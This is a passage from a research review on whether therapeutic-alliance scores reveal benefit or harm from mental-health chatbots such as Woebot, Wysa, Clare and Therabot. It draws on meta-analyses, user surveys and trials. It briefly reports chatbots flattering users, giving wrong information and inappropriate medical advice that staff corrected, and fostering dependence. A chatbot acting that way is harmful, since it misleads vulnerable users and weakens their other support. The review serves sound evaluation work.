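Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, examined whether changes in alliance came before or after changes in symptoms. They used 17 datasets with 5,350 patients in nine countries, and compared each patient with themselves over the first seven sessions. After a session with a better alliance than usual, patients tended to arrive at the next one with fewer symptoms than usual. But patients who arrived with fewer symptoms than usual also tended to rate the alliance higher at the end of that session. So both sides of the dispute are partly right. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of stable traits, such as a generally agreeable nature, but not of events that change both alliance and symptoms, such as a new job.

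An alliance score therefore partly reflects how the client already feels. For anyone monitoring a service, a drop below a client's usual rating may deserve more attention than a steady, middling score.

### Alliance at a distance

Most of these clients met their therapist in person, whereas clients usually reach an AI counsellor through a screen. The 2018 synthesis separately analysed 23 samples treated by internet, email, video or telephone and found almost the same correlation, 0.275. Two later meta-analyses with more samples found weaker correlations. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024), which covers video and telephone therapy, reports 0.15 across 34 samples. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) reports 0.21 across 40 samples with 2,864 participants, which is equivalent to about 4% of the variance in outcomes.

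The 2026 analysis also separates the three components. Agreement on tasks correlated with outcome at 0.25, agreement on goals at 0.19, and the bond at 0.12, which explains little more than 1% of the variance. *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders*, an earlier meta-analysis, also found a stronger correlation for tasks, at 0.28, than for the bond. The bond, or fondness for the counsellor, is thus the weakest predictor of benefit in internet-based treatment. An evaluator who reports only an overall alliance score, or only the bond, leaves out the more useful task and goal scores.

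van Lotringen, Jeken and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Relations*, reviewed 23 studies of therapy conducted in writing. Clients' average rating was 5.66 out of 7, and 8 of the 10 studies that tested for a correlation with outcome found a significant one. People can evidently form a strong alliance with a therapist they know only through messages. But there was a human therapist at the other end. The reviewers excluded self-help programs without one, and in almost all the treatments the therapist replied some time later, mainly with feedback on exercises. Whether the link with outcome holds when software writes the replies is a question for trials of AI counsellors.

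### Motivational interviewing fidelity and behaviour

In *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018) tested both links in the theory of MI, from the counsellor's behaviour to change talk and from change talk to the client's later behaviour. They analysed 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Most of the studies concerned alcohol or drugs, and three quarters of the samples were people who had not sought treatment. The team obtained correlations from the original researchers for 34 studies, which reduces the usual bias towards published, significant results.

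| Measure from the session | What it correlates with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent behaviours | Amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Number of MI-consistent behaviours | Amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Number of MI-inconsistent behaviours | Amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| MI-consistent share of counsellor behaviours | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.11 |
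| Complex share of reflections | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.05 |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk | Worse behaviour at follow-up | 0.19 |
| Amount of change talk | Behaviour at follow-up | About zero |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | Better behaviour at follow-up | 0.16 |
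| Empathy rating | Better behaviour at follow-up | 0.04 (not significant) |
| MI spirit rating | Better behaviour at follow-up | 0.04 (not significant) |

Magill and colleagues accept that session length could explain part of the two largest figures, because longer sessions contain more of every kind of talk. Using shares instead of counts avoids this problem, and the links are then weaker. If counsellors influenced later drinking only through the balance of client talk, the MI-consistent share of counsellor talk would correlate with drinking at about 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.02, which is 0.03% of the variance.

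Two of the MITI's four summary scores with published thresholds, the share of complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio, have the weakest links to client talk in the table. The best predictor of behaviour was the amount of sustain talk, which the MITI does not measure. An evaluator would need the MISC or another code that covers the client.

*A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome* (Pace et al., 2017) found similar results across 19 studies. Ratings of empathy, MI spirit and change talk did not predict outcomes, while sustain talk (talk against change) predicted worse ones. A trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, also suggests that reducing sustain talk is what matters for drinking.

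Pace and colleagues stress that MI has good evidence behind it as a treatment, but the evidence that higher fidelity scores predict better outcomes is weak. This may be because the counsellors in these studies varied so little. Almost all of them were good, because clinical trials train and monitor counsellors. Their empathy ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5, and they rarely confronted or warned clients. With so little variation, even an important skill would correlate weakly with outcomes. AI counsellors may vary far more, in which case fidelity could predict more about them, but the human trials cannot establish this.

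Some of these outcomes overlap with safety, since a return to heavy drinking is an adverse event. But the studies measured how much people drank, used drugs or gambled at follow-up, which would not reveal whether a counsellor had missed a suicide risk.

### How researchers measure harm

The Vanderbilt Negative Indicators Scale was an early attempt to score harm from recordings. According to *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, raters listened to taped sessions and scored 42 items, such as a poor relationship, unrealistic expectations and errors in technique. Errors in technique had the strongest association with outcome. A warm relationship may therefore not be enough, but the evaluation covered only two samples, of 10 and 18 patients, and raters' agreement was erratic.

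Later instruments mostly ask the client. *Internet-delivered therapist-assisted cognitive behavioral therapy for gambling disorder* used the 20-question form of the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ). Clients say whether each kind of negative effect occurred during treatment, and rate the impact of those that did from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely negative"). Someone who reports four effects and rates them 1, 2, 2 and 3 scores 8 out of 80. Clients can also say whether they blame the treatment. The questions range from increased stress to suicidal thoughts, so two clients who both score 4 may be in very different situations. Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret the totals, according to *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered therapies that used both the NEQ and an alliance scale.

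Therapists use the UE-ATR checklist, which the German psychiatrist Michael Linden published in 2013, to judge which unwanted events were caused by treatment. They first note every unwanted event during treatment, whatever its cause, and then rate how severe it was and how likely it is that treatment caused it. UE stands for "unwanted event" and ATR for "adverse treatment reaction", which is an unwanted event caused by correctly delivered treatment. Harm from incorrectly delivered treatment is classed as malpractice. Suppose a client with a phobia has nightmares after a well-conducted exposure exercise and also loses a job because the factory closes. Both are unwanted events, but only the nightmares are an adverse treatment reaction.

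That distinction can hide the cases that matter most for safety. *Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy* used a 21-item inventory that also covers dependency on the therapist, but calculated a side-effect score only for patients who reported no malpractice or unethical behaviour. This makes sense for studying the side effects of sound therapy, but anyone auditing an AI counsellor would want to look at the excluded patients first. There is also no standard instrument for measuring harm. *No pain, no gain revisited* cites a review of eight instruments that found no consensus on which kinds of harm are most important, and poor measurement properties in several of the instruments.

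In some studies, the same clients completed an alliance questionnaire and the NEQ. One is *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care*, a feasibility study with Swedish university students. Midway through treatment, alliance ratings averaged 68 out of 84 on a twelve-item scale. Of the 22 students who answered the NEQ, 16 reported negative effects that they attributed to the treatment. Most were mild, and the most common was stress. Four participants left early, three of them because of stress. The researchers recorded no adverse events. Side effects were therefore frequent even though the average alliance was high, but averages cannot show whether the students with side effects had weaker alliances than the others.

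The timing and wording of the measures limit what such pairings can show. The gambling trial measured the alliance four weeks into treatment and negative effects at the end, which is the right order for testing prediction. *StudiCare procrastination*, a trial of an online program for students, omitted the NEQ's question about suicidal thoughts because the program was about health promotion. That may be reasonable for students who procrastinate, but the omitted question is the one closest to clinical safety.

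Many trials have not looked for harm. Jonsson and colleagues (2014) reviewed 132 trials of psychological treatments published in 2010, and only 28 (21%) showed any sign of monitoring patients for harm. Just four described both the adverse events and the method for collecting them. Monitoring may have improved since then, but about two thirds of the studies in the 2018 alliance synthesis were already in its 2011 predecessor.

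Trainers also assess counsellors in role plays with actors or colleagues, much as AI counsellors are tested on simulated clients. The meta-analyses above do not show that competence in a role play predicts harm to real clients. The alliance synthesis excluded studies without clinical samples, and the MI studies followed changes in behaviour. To establish the link, researchers would have to score counsellors in role plays and then track adverse events among their real clients. Until someone does this, it is an assumption that role-play scores predict harm.

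### Why a real correlation can miss rare harm

Suppose 1,000 clients rate their alliance and researchers split them at the median into two groups of 500. With the correlation of 0.278, about 295 clients in the stronger-alliance group do better than the median client, compared with 205 in the weaker-alliance group. That difference is easy to see. Now suppose a weak alliance also doubles the risk of severe harm, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The expected number of severe harm cases is then 0.5 in the stronger group and 1 in the weaker one, and there is a 53% chance that the weaker group will have no more cases than the stronger one.

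A study needs about 100 clients, the average in the 2018 synthesis, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.278. It would need about 47,000 to have the same chance of detecting the doubled risk. That is more clients than all the studies in the synthesis had combined, so pooling them would not be enough even if every study had recorded severe harm.

Even if low alliance were known to predict severe harm, the score could still be a poor way to identify clients at risk. In a hypothetical service with 10,000 clients, ten of whom come to severe harm, staff might review the 1,000 clients with the lowest alliance scores. If three of the ten harmed clients were in that group, staff would review 1,000 people to find those three and would miss the other seven.

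A study that starts from cases of harm is far more efficient. If researchers compared the earlier alliance scores of about 140 clients who came to severe harm with those of 140 similar clients who came to no harm, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling of risk. They could only do this if the service had saved the scores and somebody had found out about the harm.

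## User surveys of alliance with chatbots

The claim that people bond with chatbots as they do with therapists rests largely on two surveys, one of Woebot users and one of Wysa users. Both apps teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The surveys covered an earlier generation of software. Woebot led users through short scripted conversations in which they mostly chose from preset answers. Wysa let users type freely and used AI to classify their messages, but its staff had written the replies. Such chatbots can misclassify a message about suicide, but they cannot produce a new argument supporting a delusion, as a generative model can.

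### The Woebot and Wysa surveys

In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) surveyed adults who signed up for Woebot in two periods between November 2019 and August 2020. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 (20%) answered the WAI-SR and a two-question depression screen within five days of first using the app. The questions appeared inside the chat, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist". More than half of respondents screened positive for depression. The bond score averaged 3.84 out of 5 overall and 3.78 among users with the worst possible depression score.

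Users agreed most with "Woebot and I respect each other", at 4.20. They agreed least that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change, at 2.53, and the average for tasks was only 2.99. Woebot's daily conversations lasted five to ten minutes, so most respondents had probably spent less than an hour with it. That left them little time to learn much and not enough to test the relationship. The "human-level bonds" in the title refer to the bond component of alliance, which predicts benefit least in internet-based treatment with human therapists. All five authors worked for Woebot Health, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and they declined to share the data because it is proprietary.

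Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, ran a similar survey in December 2021. They invited 67,215 new users, and 1,205 (under 2%) consented, finished the questionnaire and screened positive for anxiety or depression. Others may have answered without meeting the symptom threshold. The overall score averaged 3.64 and the bond score 3.98. Among the 226 who answered again three days later, the averages were 3.75 and 4.05. The researchers' own tests found no significant change, although the abstract describes the scores as improving over time. Two of the four authors worked for Wysa and designed the study.

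Beatty and colleagues also searched users' messages for keywords that might indicate a bond or its absence. They found 212 users who expressed gratitude, 87 who addressed the agent as if it were a person, 15 who were dissatisfied and 6 who mentioned a negative effect. One of these six said deep breathing made them angry. None of the search categories covered self-harm or other danger. The researchers present the message "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems" as a sign of bonding, but a clinician concerned about dependence would want to know whether that user had anybody else.

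### Comparison groups and the 3.45 cut-off

Neither survey had its own comparison group. Both teams compared their average bond scores with those from earlier studies, chiefly 4.0 for outpatients in individual therapy and 3.8 for people in group CBT, but did not test the differences statistically. Both described a bond score of 3.45 or more as high.

The cut-off comes from *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* (Jasper, Weise and colleagues, 2014), which compared group CBT with internet-based CBT for chronic tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. Jasper and colleagues had no suitable norms for the WAI-SR, so they divided up the response scale themselves, labelling averages up to 2.44 low, 2.45 to 3.44 medium, and 3.45 or above high. The boundary between medium and high is therefore about midway between "fairly often" and "very often". They did not derive this boundary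 from clients' outcomes, and they had excluded acutely suicidal people from the trial. By the same labels, Woebot's goal, task and overall scores are medium.

| Group | When asked | Goal | Task | Bond | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot users | Within 5 days | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.84 | 3.36 |
| Wysa users, first survey | Within 5 days | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Wysa users, second survey | 3 days later | 3.70 | 3.50 | 4.05 | 3.75 |
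| Tinnitus, group CBT | Week 2 | 3.77 | 3.27 | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Tinnitus, group CBT | Week 9 | 4.32 | 3.98 | 4.30 | 4.20 |
| Tinnitus, internet CBT | Week 2 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| Tinnitus, internet CBT | Week 9 | 3.79 | 3.14 | 3.84 | 3.59 |

The 3.8 for group CBT is the average score of 26 people with tinnitus in their second week of treatment. By the ninth week the average had risen to 4.30, well above either app's score. The comparison is also between people with different problems, since the app users were mostly depressed or anxious and the group members were being treated for tinnitus.

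Darcy and colleagues add that users bonded more with Woebot than with internet-only CBT. But participants in the internet programme had a human therapist, who spent about 14 minutes a week exchanging written messages with each of them. Some said early on that they knew too little about this therapist to answer the questions, which may explain the very low bond score of 1.92. The programme still reduced distress about tinnitus as much as the treatment it was compared with, even though their early bond scores differed by almost two points. If treatments with such different bond scores can help equally, then similar bond scores are weak evidence that a chatbot helps as much as a therapist.

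### Who is left to answer

People who dislike an app tend to delete it, so its average rating describes only the users who stayed. This is called survivorship bias. Suppose that 1,000 people try an AI counsellor, and that 300 of them would rate the alliance 4.5, 300 would rate it 3.5 and 400 would rate it 2.0. By the fifth day, 240 of the first group, 150 of the second and 40 of the third remain. Of these, 120, 50 and 10 respectively answer the questionnaire, and a few answer again three days later.

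| Stage | Would rate 4.5 | Would rate 3.5 | Would rate 2.0 | Total | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start using the agent | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 | 3.20 |
| Still using it on day 5 | 240 | 150 | 40 | 430 | 3.92 |
| Answer the first survey | 120 | 50 | 10 | 180 | 4.08 |
| Answer the second survey | 40 | 8 | 0 | 48 | 4.33 |

The true mean is 3.20, which is medium on Jasper and colleagues' scale, but the mean in the first survey is 4.08. It rises again in the second survey, even though nobody has changed their mind. The results would be the same whether the 360 people in the least satisfied group who left were bored, or some of them had told the agent about self-harm and received a useless reply.

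Nobody knows how large this effect was for the real apps, and it could even have been reversed if people who felt better stopped using them. But a gap of about half a point between the Woebot users who answered and those who are missing would be enough to bring the average bond rating for all users below 3.45. That would happen if the 80% of eligible users missing from the analysis would have given an average rating below 3.35. Ratings of human therapists have the same weakness. In the tinnitus trial, 62 people started group CBT, but the alliance averages include only the 26 who completed all three alliance questionnaires.

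Users of both apps also rated the agent while chatting with it. Someone who reads "I believe Woebot likes me" in a friendly chat with Woebot may feel rude disagreeing. Jasper and colleagues had a similar worry about group members who handed their forms to the therapist, although they cite evidence that a therapist's presence does not distort the scores. A developer could test for this effect by sending a random half of users a separate form.

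The most serious gap for clinical safety is that neither team recorded adverse events, so nobody can check whether users who came to harm had rated the alliance differently from other users. Five days is also too short for dependence or gradual worsening to show.

### What users mean by a relationship

A user could rate the bond 4 because they think of the agent as a friend or because they find it pleasant to use. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what users mean by such ratings. They had 26 university students use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order, between September 2022 and May 2023. The students took screenshots of moments that mattered to them and discussed these moments in weekly interviews.

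Of the 26 students, 18 described at least a light bond with one of the agents, including 7 of the 12 with low well-being scores at the start. Those with a clear bond compared the agent to a friend, a coach or a therapist. Those with a light bond used phrases such as "a long-distance coach", and one reported rather missing Woebot after stopping. The other eight called the agents a tool, a stranger or an acquaintance. The students were volunteers, and talking to a human researcher every week about their relationship with the agent may have made them think of it as a relationship.

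The features that strengthened the bond varied from person to person. Some wanted to choose the subject and type freely, while others preferred to follow the agent and pick from a list, especially when tired. Students felt closer to an agent that referred to something they had told it earlier, gave advice they could use or wrote informally. Repetition put them off. One student, who got the same reply after every report of an average mood, said it made them feel a little lonely.

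Some chatbot behaviours that weakened a bond are ones that a safe counsellor needs. One student felt uncomfortable because an agent kept asking about problems. Another told Wysa about being in a bad mood and hoped for comfort, but "it just sent me a bunch of hotlines". If the student was in no danger, this was a false alarm, but an agent that never risks false alarms will miss some real emergencies. Xu and colleagues still classed this student as having a bond with Wysa, so a summary of the relationship can leave out an exchange that a safety reviewer would want to read.

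Trust was also part of the bond, and much of it was about privacy. One student trusted Woebot because "It will not speak out about what I said", and another did not worry about leaks. Xu and colleagues reported these beliefs but did not set out to check how the companies handled the data. Users who are sure that nobody will see their messages may disclose more, but they may also be wrong, or may feel betrayed if they disclose suicidal intent and the service alerts someone.

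### Surveys of generative systems

Researchers have since begun to survey users of agents that compose their own replies, such as Clare, which uses a large language model and works by voice or text. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a 2025 survey of new Clare users, found a strong bond within three to five days, averaging 3.9 among men and 3.7 among women. The researchers used the 3.45 cut-off and compared their results with those for Woebot, Wysa and the tinnitus group, extending the earlier comparisons to a different kind of software. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed Clare users over four and eight weeks, which allows time for the relationship to change.

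The bond scores for Clare are close to those for the scripted apps. The samples differ, so this does not prove that users bond equally with both kinds of agent. But if a score barely changes when an agent can write anything instead of only sending prepared text, it is probably a poor measure of the new dangers that this freedom brings.

The Clare survey also found that the bond was especially strong in lonely users and that users with more severe symptoms tended to report a stronger alliance. For Woebot, the bond was almost unrelated to depression (correlation −0.04). Lonely people may rate Clare highly because it gives them something they lack, but they may also be the users most likely to rely on it instead of on other people. A high score fits both explanations, and only follow-up of users' lives outside the chatbot could distinguish between them.

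Most people who turn to AI for support use a general chatbot instead of a dedicated app, according to Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. They surveyed 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public in Belgium between October 2025 and March 2026. All had used a chatbot for their mental health, mostly ChatGPT. On the Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI), which runs from 6 to 42, the students averaged 26.4 and the public 29.1. That is 4.4 and 4.9 per statement on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, so both groups' ratings were mildly positive on average.

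People with higher alliance scores used the chatbot more often, with a correlation of 0.36 among the students and 0.26 among the public. Developers usually welcome frequent use as engagement, but it could also reflect dependence. Bernaerts and colleagues asked about negative experiences, and 4% of the students and 11% of the public reported some, including flattery, wrong information and bad effects in real life. They compared alliance with the frequency and length of use but not with these experiences, although they had both answers from the same people. Among members of the public who were in treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist about the chatbot, so those therapists could not have looked out for harm from it.

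The way such surveys recruit participants can introduce survivorship bias. Bernaerts and colleagues used LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures to recruit members of the public who used chatbots in this way. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, recruited 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support, which excluded anyone who tried it once, got a frightening answer and never went back.

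A pilot study of another chatbot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), found higher alliance scores among people who felt emotionally safe, heard and understood. This feeling of emotional safety is different from clinical safety. Trials can compare alliance with measured outcomes, as with Therabot, a generative agent, and CanRelax, an app for people with cancer. Therabot's users gave an average alliance rating of about 3.6, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) studied CanRelax in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*.

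### Questionnaires rewritten for software

Researchers can quickly reword the WAI-SR for an agent by replacing "therapist" with the agent's name, but most of the evidence that the WAI-SR works comes from people rating human therapists. For example, *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* cites studies of psychotherapy to justify using it. Three groups of researchers have instead adapted or built questionnaires for software.

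The D-WAI, the short digital version that Henson and colleagues proposed in 2019, has six statements, two each for goals, tasks and bond. One goal statement is "I trusted the app to guide me towards my personal goals", according to *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial*, a plan for testing an app with adolescents. One bond statement is that the app encouraged the user to make progress. This wording avoids asking whether software can like or respect anyone, but it also changes what the questionnaire measures. The original goal statements are about agreement, whereas the quoted goal statement is about trusting the app to lead.

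According to the trial plan, early evidence on the D-WAI is positive, but the questionnaire still needs rigorous testing. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps* (2026), the whole questionnaire had a good internal consistency of 0.85, but the two task statements reached only 0.40, which is poor. An evaluator should therefore not report the task score separately, although it would be useful. Published descriptions also differ on the direction of the scale. Bernaerts and colleagues score strong agreement as 7, while Xu and colleagues describe it as 1, which would mean that a low total indicates a strong alliance.

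Berry, Salter and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Therapeutic Alliance in the Context of mHealth Interventions*, adapted the Agnew Relationship Measure for apps. The original has 28 statements covering bond, partnership, confidence in the therapist, openness and the client's initiative. The team interviewed 9 people who had used an app for early psychosis, and asked 14 other patients and 10 staff how relevant each statement was to an app. Many objected to statements that treated the app as human, such as those about working together. The team kept 8 statements, reworded 16, dropped 4 and added 1 to produce the 25-statement mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM). This procedure shows that the content makes sense to users and staff, but not that the scores predict anything. von Wulffen, Marciniak and colleagues (2023), in *German Version of the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure*, have since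 translated the questionnaire into German and tested its validity.

The draft of the mARM came closer to measuring safety than the other questionnaires. One statement was "I feel influenced by the app in ways that are not beneficial to me". Of the 19 people who rated it, 10 thought it quite or highly relevant and 6 thought it irrelevant. Another draft statement was about being dependent on the app. Like the WAI-SR statements, these can only pick up harm that the user has noticed.

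Berry and colleagues added only one statement, "The app is like having a member of my care team in my pocket". It came from interviews in which one man described wanting the app when he was in complete panic and couldn't reach his care coordinator by telephone. Agreement with the statement counts as a sign of alliance, but it could equally be a sign of misplaced trust if the app cannot call anyone.

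*Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory* (Ashur, Saar and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire that keeps the traditional components of alliance (goals, tasks and bond) and adds three subscales. These cover whether users can relate to a human-like figure or the people behind the program, whether the program makes them feel responsible for keeping up with it, and how emotionally invested they are, including whether they fear disappointing themselves or the program. The team's earlier studies suggest that these additions may predict outcomes better than the traditional components do, though the researchers call the findings preliminary.

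Ashur and colleagues analysed interviews with 16 parents who had used a digital training program, and written answers from 64, to check whether users would raise these subjects unprompted. In the written answers, 80% of parents mentioned tasks and 58% mentioned relating to the program, but none mentioned a bond with it. The program was not a chatbot, so chatbot users might answer differently. The researchers also criticise statements such as "The program and I respect each other" as awkward and likely to make people treat software as human. The equivalent statement got the highest rating of all twelve in both the Woebot and the Wysa surveys. Some of the apparent bond may therefore come from the wording of the question.

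Some evidence suggests that alliance with software is related to how users feel. *Evidence for Bidirectional, Cross-Lagged Associations Between Alliance and Psychological Distress* reports that, among 302 people who used a meditation app for four weeks, changes in alliance and distress were linked in both directions, as they are in human therapy. This supports using alliance scores to study benefit, but measuring distress is not the same as recording harm.

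None of the three questionnaires has a subscale for harm, over-reliance or misplaced trust. On some of their statements, these problems could even raise the alliance score, because users score higher if they trust the app to lead, feel that it is part of their care team or fear disappointing it. To measure these problems, an evaluator has to ask separate questions, as Bernaerts and colleagues did about negative experiences, and keep the answers out of the alliance total.

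## Controlled trials that recorded alliance, benefit and adverse events

Unlike surveys of chatbot users, controlled trials can link how people feel about an agent to what happens to them afterwards, if they record alliance, symptoms and harm in the same people. Few record all three. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, most studies of chatbots that teach CBT did not assess alliance directly. None reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to the chatbot, but this is limited reassurance because many gave no information about adverse events.

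### An exercise coach designed to be liked

In the early 2000s, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard at MIT tested an exercise coach called Laura, an early case of researchers using the Working Alliance Inventory to assess a computer agent. Laura was an animated character that spoke aloud, and users replied by choosing phrases from a menu. Sessions lasted about ten minutes a day for a month. One group used a relational version that made small talk, joked, responded to their feelings and referred back to earlier conversations. Another group used a plain version that gave the same exercise advice with almost none of this. A third group recorded their exercise without Laura. Of the 101 people who started, 89 completed the month.

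Users filled in the full 36-item questionnaire on days 7 and 27. Bickmore and Picard reworded some statements to suit a machine. For example, users could agree that Laura understood them "at least in the best way she can". On day 27, the bond score averaged 4.64 out of 7 for the relational version and 4.33 for the plain one. Both versions scored 4.86 on goals, and their task scores were nearly identical. Users of the relational version also liked Laura more. At the end of the last conversation, 69% of them chose to tell her they would miss her instead of just saying goodbye, compared with 35% of users of the plain version.

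The stronger bond did not lead to more exercise. Near the end of the month, users of the relational version were active for at least 30 minutes on 6.22 days a week, and users of the plain version on 6.25. People without Laura were active for that long on 5.32 days, but the difference between them and Laura users was statistically significant only among those who had been least active.

The trial was too small to rule out a slight benefit from the bond. Bond scores for the two versions differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the bond predicts exercise as weakly as it predicts outcomes in internet-based treatment (a correlation of 0.12), that difference would increase exercise by only about 0.04 standard deviations, an effect that would take roughly 10,000 people per group to detect. A developer can therefore make an agent noticeably more likeable with little gain in how much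 it helps users.

All three groups exercised less once the month-long programme stopped, and the drop was slightly larger among users of the relational version. Three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. Both observations are relevant to dependence. Bickmore and Picard suggested weaning users off gradually, but added that people might have no reason to stop using something so cheap. That may be true of an exercise coach, but if clients of an AI counsellor pleaded to keep it, someone should find out what other support they had. The trial did not measure injuries or other adverse events.

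### Therabot

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot, an AI counsellor that generates its own replies. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it unprompted for four more. Users sent 260 messages on average, according to the National Elf Service's summary of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

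After four weeks, Therabot's users had improved by an average of 6.13 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire, compared with 2.63 points for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the figures were 7.93 and 4.22. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more among Therabot's users, by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations at four weeks. These effects are large, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not a human therapist. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were receiving other treatment. A five-point fall in one person's depression score is usually considered meaningful. The average user improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups at four weeks was only 3.5 points.

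The overall alliance score averaged 3.59 out of 5, which Heinz and colleagues judged comparable to that of people in outpatient psychotherapy. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional. As with the Woebot and Wysa surveys, the ratings of human therapists came from a different group of people, so the trial did not test whether the same clients would have rated a therapist higher. Ratings of Therabot also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27, which is large for a five-point scale, so a good many were poor despite the respectable average.

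The safety record is more detailed than in most trials because trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care, describes Therabot's procedure for high-risk conversations. The chatbot kept talking and tried to help, a flashing button connected the user to 988, a text line or 911, and a member of the care team called or texted to assess the danger.

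In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 28 times among 106 people, about once for every 1,000 messages that users sent. Yet *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a 2026 pilot study of another chatbot, cites the trial as having had no adverse events. Both descriptions can be accurate, because there may be no adverse event to count if staff telephone a user who mentions suicide and the user comes to no harm. But a reader who saw only the second description would not learn how often staff had to intervene.

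### Could the alliance score have revealed the incidents?

Readers could not have detected the inappropriate replies from the average score of 3.59. If each of the 13 replies went to a different user, and each of those users lowered their rating by a full point, the average would have fallen by 0.12. That is the same as its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance.

Individual ratings might be more informative, but users will not give Therabot a lower rating for inappropriate medical advice that they believe, and despair can lower a rating even when Therabot responded well. The rating may also reflect the person who telephoned, since a user who felt looked after following that call could rate Therabot higher.

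The researchers could check this directly, since the ratings and the interventions came from the same trial. Even if the 28 interventions involved 28 different people, a comparison with the other 78 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 points or more, but a difference that large would be worth knowing about. The Therabot team also did not examine whether its alliance scores were related to improvement, as Schläpfer and colleagues point out.

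### Alliance and later distress in CanRelax

Schläpfer and colleagues did examine that relationship for CanRelax, the app for people with cancer. Its agent, Lumy, follows prewritten rules and coaches users once a week on relaxation and mindfulness exercises. In the original randomised trial, the app reduced distress. For the later analysis, the researchers pooled everyone who had received the app and tested whether users who reported a better alliance at week 4 were less distressed at week 10. They adjusted for distress at the start, age, sex and how much users had expected the app to help.

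| Alliance score at week 4 | Average (out of 5) | Correlation with distress at week 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |
| Task | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Goal | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |

A negative correlation means that a better alliance went with less distress. The overall correlation corresponds to about 3% of the variance left after the adjustments, although the researchers put it at about 5%. The task score was the lowest of the three components and had the strongest link with later distress, while the bond score was the highest and had the weakest link. Internet treatment with human therapists shows the same pattern. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference in strength could be due to chance. Many users also gave the bond the highest possible rating, so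 bond scores varied little, which limited how well they could predict distress.

The team measured the alliance six weeks before the outcome, which makes this stronger evidence than a survey. But they did not adjust for improvement during the first four weeks, and that improvement may have raised the alliance ratings. The analysis also covers only 117 of 277 people, because the other 160 did not provide enough follow-up data. The two groups were similar at the start, but those who left may have been getting worse.

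CanRelax provides almost no evidence about crises. The team excluded people with suicidal thoughts and told them where to get help. They also removed the question about suicide from the distress questionnaire, and the analysis includes no count of adverse events. The trial could still provide some evidence about gradual worsening. Average distress fell from 16.2 to 11.9 on a 45-point scale, but some users may have become more distressed. The data are public and include alliance ratings from week 4, so other researchers could check whether those users gave lower ratings than the rest.

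### When the questionnaire does not fit

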